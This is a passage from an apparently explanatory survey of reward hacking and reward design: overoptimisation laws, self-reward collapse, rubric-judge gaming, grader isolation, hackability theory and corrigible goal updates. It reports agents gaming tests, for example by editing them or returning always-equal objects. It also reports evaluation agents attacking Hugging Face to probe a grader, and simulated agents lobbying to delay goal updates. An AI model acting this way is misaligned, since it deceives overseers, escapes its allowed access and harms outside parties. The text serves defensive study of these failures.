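Developers can then optimise against the model by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Both methods produce a new policy π, and researchers usually measure how much it differs from the starting policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from π. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

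The comparisons cover only a small part of what a policy could write, and the scores are roughly right within that part. Optimisation selects for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish several ways this goes wrong, two of which explain most of what they measured.

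One is noise. Suppose the model's score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both following a bell curve. When the score rises by 1, the true quality then rises on average by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind makes the real gains smaller than they appear, but it never makes further optimisation harmful.

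Real harm comes when the policy produces answers outside the range of the data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that length means quality. Training then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any that people judged, where extra length no longer helps. Because training favours high scores, it leads the policy to answers that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other experiments write very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones.

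### The rise and fall of true reward

To measure the effect, the experimenters needed to know the true quality of many answers, and human judgements would have cost too much. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept 10% of these comparisons for validation. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then trained a policy against one of the small models and used the gold reward to measure its real progress.

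With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling.

A policy that hasn't moved from its starting point scores 0. The constant α measures the early gain, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it.

Under both formulas, the gold reward rises to a peak and then declines. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1, and the gold reward returns to its starting level at log d = α/β, about 2.7 times the peak distance. Any further training leaves the policy worse than it was before training began. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady improvement.

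The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train against them for longer before quality fell. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A common safeguard is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting point, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although this result may depend on the training settings.

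The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its two scores was almost the same. This fits poorly with the evidence that more capable agents find more loopholes, but the experiment compared only two sizes of GPT-3-era policy. Gao and colleagues thought these policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for policies that could.

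Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and refit the reward model. If α and β stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up, splitting the training into k rounds raises the final gold reward by βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes refitting as a way to slow the problem, with benefits that shrink each round.

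### What later work confirms and qualifies

The same curve appears in direct preference methods, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

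The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clean rule for how much preference data a given amount of optimisation requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In a simplified setting, they prove that the real gain can be no larger than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. A policy that has to stay close to its starting point can't gain much, however good its reward model. And M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers, so optimisation can find nothing better than the best relevant answer among them. The logarithm appears because, for qualities that follow a bell curve, the best of N draws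 lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimisation can only add risk. Adding data helps little because of the logarithm. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

The experiments repeated the earlier setup at a larger scale. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For each reward model, the researchers measured the highest gold reward that optimisation reached on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. When the labels had no noise, the predicted √(log M) curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, a plain log M curve fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but the data rule out much faster growth, such as gains proportional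 to M or √M.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning. They trained no policy and used no human labels, so their work supports the claim that optimisation is useful only up to a point, but doesn't retest how reinforcement learning behaves beyond that point.

### Why DeepSeek used rules for reasoning

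*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek chose between these kinds of reward for a model that solves problems by reasoning at length. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer, written in a required format, with the known solution. For programming, it ran the submitted code on prepared test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, went to answers that put their reasoning inside designated tags, whatever that reasoning contained. With these rewards alone, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

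The company decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged whole answers or single steps, because it had found that policies game such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to close the loopholes would have needed more computing power and a more complicated training process. Learned step rewards also encourage padding.

Rules couldn't cover everything users ask for, so DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general requests. Its helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model supplying the preferences. The developers randomised the order of the answers in each pair and kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, because length is the most obvious false clue. Even so, in one run the helpfulness reward rose while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems. In the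 final stage of training they therefore used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, a form of early stopping, which is the remedy the 2022 curves suggest.

That run shows that a learned reward for one kind of task can damage performance on another. It used a reward model for helpfulness, so it doesn't show how well a model trained to check mathematical answers would have withstood the same optimisation.

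Rewards that a program can check have remained in use since then. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) calls them a central ingredient in training reasoning models. They too have loopholes, which coding agents have exploited by special-casing the tests. They also require someone to know the right answer or write the tests.

### A model's own majority vote as its reward

Some researchers have tried to do without known answers by letting the model reward itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) divides these rewards into those based on the model's certainty in its answer and those based on agreement among several of its answers.

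*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 32 times, and every attempt that gave the most common answer earned a reward of 1. If 14 attempts gave the answer 12 and no other answer was as common, those 14 earned the reward whether or not 12 was right. Early in training, the most common answer was right often enough for this reward to help.

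On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on separate test problems at first rose as fast as it did in training with the true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the original model's accuracy and 75% of what training with true answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, while accuracy in training with true answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the model's reward and KL divergence rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which could be right only by coincidence. This earned the maximum reward because 32 identical answers form a perfect majority.

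*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the model's most likely answer to a problem towards certainty, even if that answer is wrong. This explains why the model grows more confident in individual mistakes, but not why it would give the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* offers an explanation. A parameter that affects only one problem receives a training signal from that problem alone, whereas a parameter that shifts all answers in the same direction, for example towards a particular number, receives a signal from every problem. Removing this shared direction prevented the collapse to a single answer, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

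The collapse also grew with the size of the training set, which fits another result from Shafayat and colleagues. When they trained the model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on a consistent answer to nearly every problem, and its accuracy held up.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones left out. The accuracy of the majority answers fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. Leaving out the wrong answers kept training stable, so they probably caused the drop. A developer can leave them out only by knowing which answers are wrong, so the finding helps more with explaining the drop than with preventing it.

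The early gains may not carry over to other models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tried both kinds of self-generated reward on several models, and all but one had problems during long training. The exception, a smaller mathematics model from the same family as Shafayat's, stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps when its own certainty set the reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which explains when majority votes can replace verification, still calls the conditions for success unsettled and notes that some reported gains may come from spurious rewards or from test problems already in the training data.

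Reports also differ on how much the collapse destroys. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained by majority vote kept most of their structured reasoning but put a consistent wrong answer in the final box. They did about as well on coding and general-knowledge tests as before the collapse. Certainty rewards instead concentrated the model's output on a small set of words and word fragments.

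Two of the remedies that Shafayat and colleagues tried restore a fixed standard. In one, they held back 1% of the problems, with their true answers, and used them to decide when to stop training. In the other, the original model voted on the answers to all the problems before training, and those answers stayed fixed. This made training much more stable, and the model did about as well as it had with votes that changed during training. Some of the fixed answers were wrong, but the model could no longer make them worse. They also tried training only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably.

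### Rubrics applied by a judging model

A program can grade a mathematics problem by comparing the response with the one correct answer. It can't do this for summaries, advice, creative writing or most open-ended questions, where many responses would be good and no test separates them from the bad ones. For these tasks developers increasingly use rubrics. People fix a list of criteria that is as readable as a hand-written rule, but a language model, which is itself learned, judges which of them a response meets.

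A policy can exploit the judge's errors or gaps in the rubric. Suppose a rubric for summaries of medical studies awards points for stating the number of patients and the main result. A careless judge may give the first point for "a large group of patients". A careful judge won't, but if no criterion mentions invented facts, it will still give full marks to a summary that contains both facts and invents a third.

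*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these failures by comparing the judge used in training with a panel of three leading models from different developers. Stronger training judges greatly reduced the number of undeserved points but did not eliminate them, and they didn't help where the rubric left out important failings. Judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that compared the responses without it preferred the model from before training. The judges without a rubric were also language models with their own biases, not humans. Still, the result means that a rubric score can rise, even with a good judge, while the responses get worse overall.

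*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* draws on work on judges that reason before scoring, and concludes that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make them more robust to optimisation.

Researchers have begun to study which flaws in a judge a policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge and tracks how they lead to gaming during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes previously published gaming patterns and determines which ones a policy exploits when it trains against a particular judge. Developers could use such results to screen a judge before training with modest compute, since all the experiments together took about 242 GPU-hours. Screening can lead them to replace a weak judge, but if the rubric itself leaves something out, a person has to notice the omission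 and rewrite the criteria.

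## Writing, protecting and revising fixed outcome criteria

When a program can check a task's result, people can write the criteria for a good outcome by hand and keep them unchanged throughout training. They have to turn a request such as "fix this bug" into conditions the program can test. The program will reward bad work if those conditions are too loose and reject good work if they are too strict.

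### A specification for one bug fix

Suppose a payments program contains a function that divides a bill equally. For a bill of 10.00 split among three people, it returns 3.33 three times, so a cent goes missing. According to the bug report, the shares should add up to the bill. An agent receives the program's files and the report, and gets a single outcome reward when it finishes.

| Part of the specification | Requirement in this task |
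|---|---|
| Final state | The shares add up exactly to the bill, and no two differ by more than one cent. |
| Hidden tests | The function meets both requirements for the bill in the report and for several hundred random bills and group sizes. |
| What must stay true | The program still passes every test it passed before, and the function keeps its name and inputs. |
| What scores zero | Any failed test or broken condition, a crash, a timeout, or an unchanged program. |

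The tests follow the pattern of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, which OpenAI describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Each problem has tests that fail before a correct fix and pass after it, and regression tests that pass both before and after. The agent must pass all of them without seeing them.

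The reward can then be R = F × G × C. F is 1 if the program passes all the hidden tests for the bug, G is 1 if it passes all the regression tests, and C is 1 if the other conditions hold. Otherwise each is 0. Rewarding the share of tests passed would make learning easier by giving partial credit, but it can favour doing nothing over an imperfect attempt. If there are 98 regression tests and 2 tests for the bug, an agent that changes nothing earns 0.98, while one that fixes the bug but fails three regression tests earns 0.97.

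The random bills defend against code that special-cases the bill in the report. The tests also check the sum and spread of the shares instead of comparing them with one expected list, because the report doesn't specify who pays the spare cent. If the original programmer charged it to the first person, a test copied from that fix might accept only 3.34, 3.33, 3.33 and reject an equally good repair that charges the last person.

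Even so, the specification covers only what its writers thought of. An agent could fix the sum and also write every customer's bill to a public log, and no condition in the table would detect the leak.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

A good specification is little use if the agent can edit the program that applies it. The usual defence is to run the grader outside the agent's environment, on files the agent can't write, after the attempt has ended:

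1. The agent works in a sandbox that holds the program and the bug report, but no hidden tests, no later versions of the program and no internet connection through which it could find the published fix.
2. When the attempt ends, the training system shuts down the sandbox, along with any process the agent left running, and copies out only the changed source files.
3. A fresh machine loads the original program, adds those files and installs its own copies of the tests over anything the agent put in their place.
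4. The machine runs the tests. The training system records the score and deletes the machine.

Step 3 makes editing the tests pointless without penalizing it. A rule that gave zero for any change to the test folder would also penalize an honest agent for adding its own test, which is good programming practice.

The grader still has to run the agent's code, and that code may interfere with the comparison. Zhong and colleagues saw agents do this by returning an object that counted as equal to everything. To prevent this, the grader can run the repaired function in a separate process, accept only plain numbers from it, and compare them somewhere the agent's code cannot access.

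Isolating the grader from the agent is harder in live systems. If an agent's task is to correct customer records, the grader has to read the database the agent can write to, so the designers can protect only the grader's program and reference data.

### An external grader as a target

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve data called a flag as proof of success. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, the main motive seems to have been to find out how the grader worked, not to steal the answers.

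Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the vulnerability they had to use didn't allow the exploit. The agents also believed that the grader would read their transcripts to check that they had obtained the flag in the intended way, and they put much of their effort into defeating this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

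METR's account of the motive rests on the agents' messages and written reasoning. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data. The runs were an evaluation, so they don't show whether rewarding such behaviour in training would have strengthened it.

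The incident still exposes a weakness in the four steps above. They protect the grader's files, but an agent may look for information about the grader anywhere it can reach, including other organisations' systems. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, but in this incident the agent went looking for the hidden details. Designers therefore have to secure the sandbox's outside connections as carefully as the grader.

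Checking beforehand that each task is solvable would also help, because honest work on an impossible task can never earn the reward. Designers could instead let the agent report a broken task. If they reward such reports, though, a person or program has to verify them, because otherwise the agent can declare every hard task broken.

### What removing a policy achieves

Isolation works by taking away one way of earning reward. Whether that is enough depends on which policies remain. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the designer's true reward with the proxy the agent receives. Write J₁(π) for the expected total true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected total proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

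J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

The bug-fix example compares three policies, with a proxy reward of 1 when the tests pass. Editing the tests has a true reward of −1 because it hides the bug instead of fixing it.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 1 | 1 |
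| Idling | 0 | 0 |
| Editing the tests | −1 | 1 |

Switching from idling to editing the tests raises the proxy reward by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1, so the pair is hackable. If the grader installs its own tests, the agent can no longer pass by editing them. Honest repair then scores higher than idling under both rewards. Both rewards also give the same ranking of every mixture of repair and idling, because an agent that repairs the bug with probability p and otherwise idles has an expected reward of p under both.

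Real agents have far more than two policies available. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that every policy has the same total, or if both rank all policies identically. (Their abstract gives only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) Neither case helps a designer who wants a simpler stand-in for the true reward, because an agent learns nothing from a constant proxy, and a proxy with an identical ranking already contains every preference the designer has.

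The proof is short for policies that can remember what they have done. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. An agent can toss a weighted coin once at the start, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the expected total under each reward rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum. Any other policy therefore has the same expected total as one of these mixtures under the true reward, and as one of them under the proxy.

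Suppose a policy earns the same total reward as the mixture with λ = 0.3 under the true reward, and the same as the mixture with λ = 0.7 under the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then beats that policy under the true reward and loses to it under the proxy, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every policy matches the same λ under both rewards, and then the two rankings of policies are identical. Policies that depend only on the current state can't store the result of a coin toss, so for these the proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state.

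The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum under the proxy, or only those that act almost without randomness. Both sets allow small random variations in every direction, which is all the theorem requires.

Skalse and colleagues show that when the set of policies is finite, by contrast, every true reward has an informative, unhackable proxy that does not rank the policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts, meaning how often they take each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, for instance, and two rewards that distinguish those policies can only rank them in the same order or in opposite orders.

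An unhackable pair can still be unsafe. If editing the tests had a true reward of 0, the same as idling, the two rewards would not rank any two of the three policies in the table in opposite orders. The pair would then be unhackable, even though the agent could earn the full proxy reward by editing the tests. Adding a policy that repairs the bug half the time and idles otherwise would make the pair hackable. This policy scores 0.5 under both rewards, so it beats editing under the true reward and loses to it under the proxy.

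Another example from Skalse and colleagues shows when an omission from the reward is harmless. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning it above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. As a rule of thumb, an omission is harmless if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in.

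### What the hackability theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that two misordered policies exist, but not that training will find them. A hackable pair may never lead to gaming, particularly if training is brief or the bad policies are hard to reach. The definition also treats a tiny disagreement the same as a disastrous one. Because it is symmetric, it includes policies that score badly under the proxy but do something very good. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely and would not need to be prevented.

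*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. Unhackability then means that the second policy can't beat the reference under the repaired reward while doing worse under the true one. This guarantee is much weaker, but it is close to what a developer wants to know before replacing one agent with another.

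Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who write rewards by hand have to limit the available policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or use methods that don't maximise a reward. Grader isolation is one way to limit the policies, but it removes only those that depend on access to the grader.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Hand-written rewards often contain errors that a simple calculation would reveal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars, studied 10 of them closely with help from the researchers who wrote them, and found many such errors.

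They propose eight sanity checks. Four look for definite faults:

- rewards for a style of driving instead of its outcome, without any guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged
- rankings that contradict a clear human preference
- a tolerance for risk that people wouldn't accept
- loopholes that a trained agent exploits

The other four are checks for warning signs: a missing outcome that matters, an outcome the reward counts twice, a reward the designers tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

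Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly rewarded a style of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but an agent that optimises them will keep to them even when they make the outcome worse. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues checked whether reward functions contradicted human preferences by comparing two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but 7 of the 9 reward functions the researchers could evaluate gave the crash a higher total, because the reward for progress towards the destination exceeded the penalty for the collision.

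The check on risk calculates how often a car may crash before the reward function makes it better not to drive at all. Let G be the total reward for a trip and p the probability of arriving safely. The break-even point satisfies

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

If staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 10 and crashing scores −90, then driving and staying parked have equal expected scores when the probability of arriving, p, is 0.9. That reward function therefore favours driving for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but neither point matters much given the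 size of the gap.

One argument for lenient penalties is that an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty for a collision is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty as a temporary training aid and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, while the true reward stays the same.

People have to apply these checks, which limits where they can be used. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. But comparing a few totals, as in the crash example, takes very little work and would have caught seven faulty reward functions.

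### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how this practice affects a reward in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023).

The test environment is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An attempt lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

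The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true scores the agents achieved. They then changed the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They also compared rankings between learning algorithms, using 107 functions, and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. A reward function that works well in one training set-up may therefore fail in another, even when the task is the same.

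Next, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Of their reward functions, 83% worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% also worked when they were in opposite corners. The remaining 53% failed to encode the task, because the policy that was best under the reward function had a lower true score than an agent could have achieved.

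One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was the best state and gave it a reward of 1.0. They gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, which seemed tolerable, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1.0 to the worst state, being both hungry and thirsty. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ranking of states looks sensible. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

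Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their rewards, meaning they had tried and rejected a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This standard is demanding, since participants only had to produce the best agent with their own algorithm. The failure to encode the task is more worrying, because changing the algorithm can't fix a reward whose best policy is wrong.

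The experiment covered one grid, and the researchers knew the true score exactly, which designers of real tasks usually don't. The results still support using plain outcome rewards where an agent can learn from them. All the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added other incentives. That plain reward was the best one for two of the four algorithms compared.

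### Tests that reject correct repairs

A plain outcome reward is only as good as the test of the outcome. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

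OpenAI found that 35.5% of the audited problems had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they required details of the code that the description doesn't mention. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails unless the agent happens to give a function that name. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning that they checked for behaviour the description doesn't request. In one mathematics problem, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

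OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, not a random sample. Problems with faulty tests are hard to pass, so this selection was likely to include many of them. The ones OpenAI found make up about 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum, since it didn't audit the others in the same way.

OpenAI was auditing a benchmark, but the same faults would do more harm in a reward. If a narrow test rejects every correct repair that lacks some unstated detail, training can only strengthen attempts that guess the detail, remember it or game the test. Remembering is a real possibility, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention.

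OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Expert review evidently doesn't remove such faults in one pass, so anyone who trains on hand-written criteria should expect to correct them.

### Changing the specification between runs

Designers can revise the criteria between training runs. They give the specification a version number, use it unchanged for a whole run, and then review what the agent did. If the repaired bill-splitting function crashes when the bill is 0.00, they can add that case to the tests and use the new specification, version 1.1, for the whole of the next run. The agent can't edit either version or help decide what changes.

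This avoids the problem that Armstrong and colleagues described, where an agent's behaviour helps determine the reward function that scores it. An attempt in the first run earns reward under version 1.0 only. If it leads the designers to write a more generous version 1.1, the attempt receives none of the extra reward, so training doesn't strengthen the behaviour for having influenced them.

The designers can still be misled, because they base their revisions on trajectories, which may make poor work look good. They also have to decide which copy of the model to train next, because one that learned to exploit version 1.0 will carry those habits into the next run. When Anthropic found a model gaming a reward for honesty, it returned to an earlier copy.

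Knox and colleagues accept changes to the true reward only when the designers have learned something about the outcome they want by observing the agent's behaviour. The crash on a bill of 0.00 meets this condition. Repeated failures on the regression tests don't justify dropping them, since the designers still want a working program. If the agent learns too slowly, the designers can add a separate training aid and still measure success by the true reward.

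Designers can test a new version of the criteria before any agent trains on it. They can keep a set of old trajectories that people have ranked, including an honest repair, an idle attempt and each exploit found so far, and check that the new version ranks them in the same order. They should also rescore earlier agents under the new version so they can tell whether a lower score in the next run comes from a worse agent or a stricter test.

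### Updating the goals of a running agent

Some agents may need new goals while they are operating. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a way for people to change such an agent's goals without giving it a reason to interfere. The agent's reward has two layers. The payload reward function describes the current task, and authorised people can replace it through an input terminal. The container reward function never changes and refers to whichever payload function the terminal currently supplies.

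With no further safeguard, the agent could gain by persuading people to upload a more generous payload function, or by preventing them from uploading a stricter one. Holtman therefore adds a balancing term. Let i be the current payload function, p the one in force a step earlier, and s the current state. When the environment moves from s to s′, the container reward is

i(s, s′) + V_p(s) − V_i(s).

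V_p(s) is the total future reward that an ideal agent would expect from state s if p stayed in force permanently, and V_i(s) is the same for i. When nobody has changed the payload function, i and p are identical and the last two terms cancel. If somebody has changed it, the agent receives a one-off bonus to offset the reward it stands to lose, or a one-off deduction to offset the reward it stands to gain.

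Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory and can build 10 cars per step. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. People later decide they want electric cars and change the value of a petrol car to −2. Suppose ten steps remain after the change, and ignore discounting. The agent would have received 10 × 20 = 200 under the old function and can receive 10 × 10 = 100 under the new one. The balancing term adds the difference of 100, so the agent's total is 200 with or without the update.

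In a simulation, the agent could also build 9 petrol cars instead of 10 and spend the rest of its resources on lobbying to delay the update. Without the balancing term, the best policy was to lobby if lobbying was effective enough, and with enough influence the agent delayed the update permanently. With the term, the agent never lobbied, however effective lobbying was. It built petrol cars until the update and electric cars afterwards.

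Holtman proves that an agent of this kind always takes the action it would take if its present payload function were permanent. It resembles the agents Everitt and colleagues describe that ignore future changes to their reward function. Ignoring these changes makes the agent easy to correct but a poor planner. In another simulation, just before the update, the factory stopped production to install extra machinery for petrol cars, which it never used. Holtman compares this to a government office that applies a policy in full until the day it ends, even though the staff know the change is coming.

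The balancing term doesn't always remove the incentive to lobby. In a second version of the factory, people who see petrol cars still coming off the line after the update conclude that something is broken and disable the machinery that makes them. V_p(s) is the value of a future in which the agent ignores the update, so it now includes the effect of this sabotage, and the balancing term falls below the reward the agent could get by delaying the update. At intermediate levels of influence, the agent lobbied again. At high levels it stopped, because the agent in the imagined future could prevent the sabotage by lobbying, which raised the balancing term again.

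The design also doesn't protect the terminal. Holtman notes that an agent might take it apart for spare parts, or build other agents that have no terminal. The design doesn't protect people from their own mistakes either. If they ask for petrol cars again, the agent will build them.

The exact proofs also assume an ideal planner that can calculate V_p and V_i. Holtman extends the design to agents that learn a model of the world, but a language-model agent trained with group-relative rewards doesn't calculate these values in a form that a designer could insert into its reward. For such agents, changing the specification between runs is more practical.

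### Keeping a record of changes

Over many revisions, a team can lose track of why a condition exists. Details easily go missing in published research too. Of the 10 publications Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an attempt.

In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed a form of documentation called Reward Reports. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, who has an interest in the system, how the designers evaluate it, and when they will review it. The designers update the report as the system and its effects change, so it records their decisions and assumptions over time.

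For the bill-splitting task, the entry for version 1.1 would record the crash on a bill of 0.00, the test that now covers it, who approved the change and which training runs used each version. If a later agent exploits the new test, the team can see which runs it affected and what the test was for before rewriting it.

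## Why agents pad their action sequences and how a cost per action stops it

In the boat race, the agent could always raise its score by adding another lap of the lagoon, because each lap added points and brought the boat back to where it had started. Designers can look for this fault before training by adding up the reward an agent would get from a series of actions that returns it to its starting point.

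### When going round in circles pays

Suppose an attempt lasts T steps. Let O be the outcome reward, bₜ the step reward at step t, and cₜ the action cost, which is the amount the designer subtracts for that action. The agent's total reward for the attempt, called the return, is

G = O + (b₁ − c₁) + (b₂ − c₂) + … + (b_T − c_T).

A loop is a series of actions that leads back to the state in which it began. After one lap the task is as far from completion as before, so the lap changes the return only through its step rewards and costs. If the rewards add up to more than the costs, an agent that maximises its return will keep going round until the attempt ends. To prevent this, every loop must satisfy

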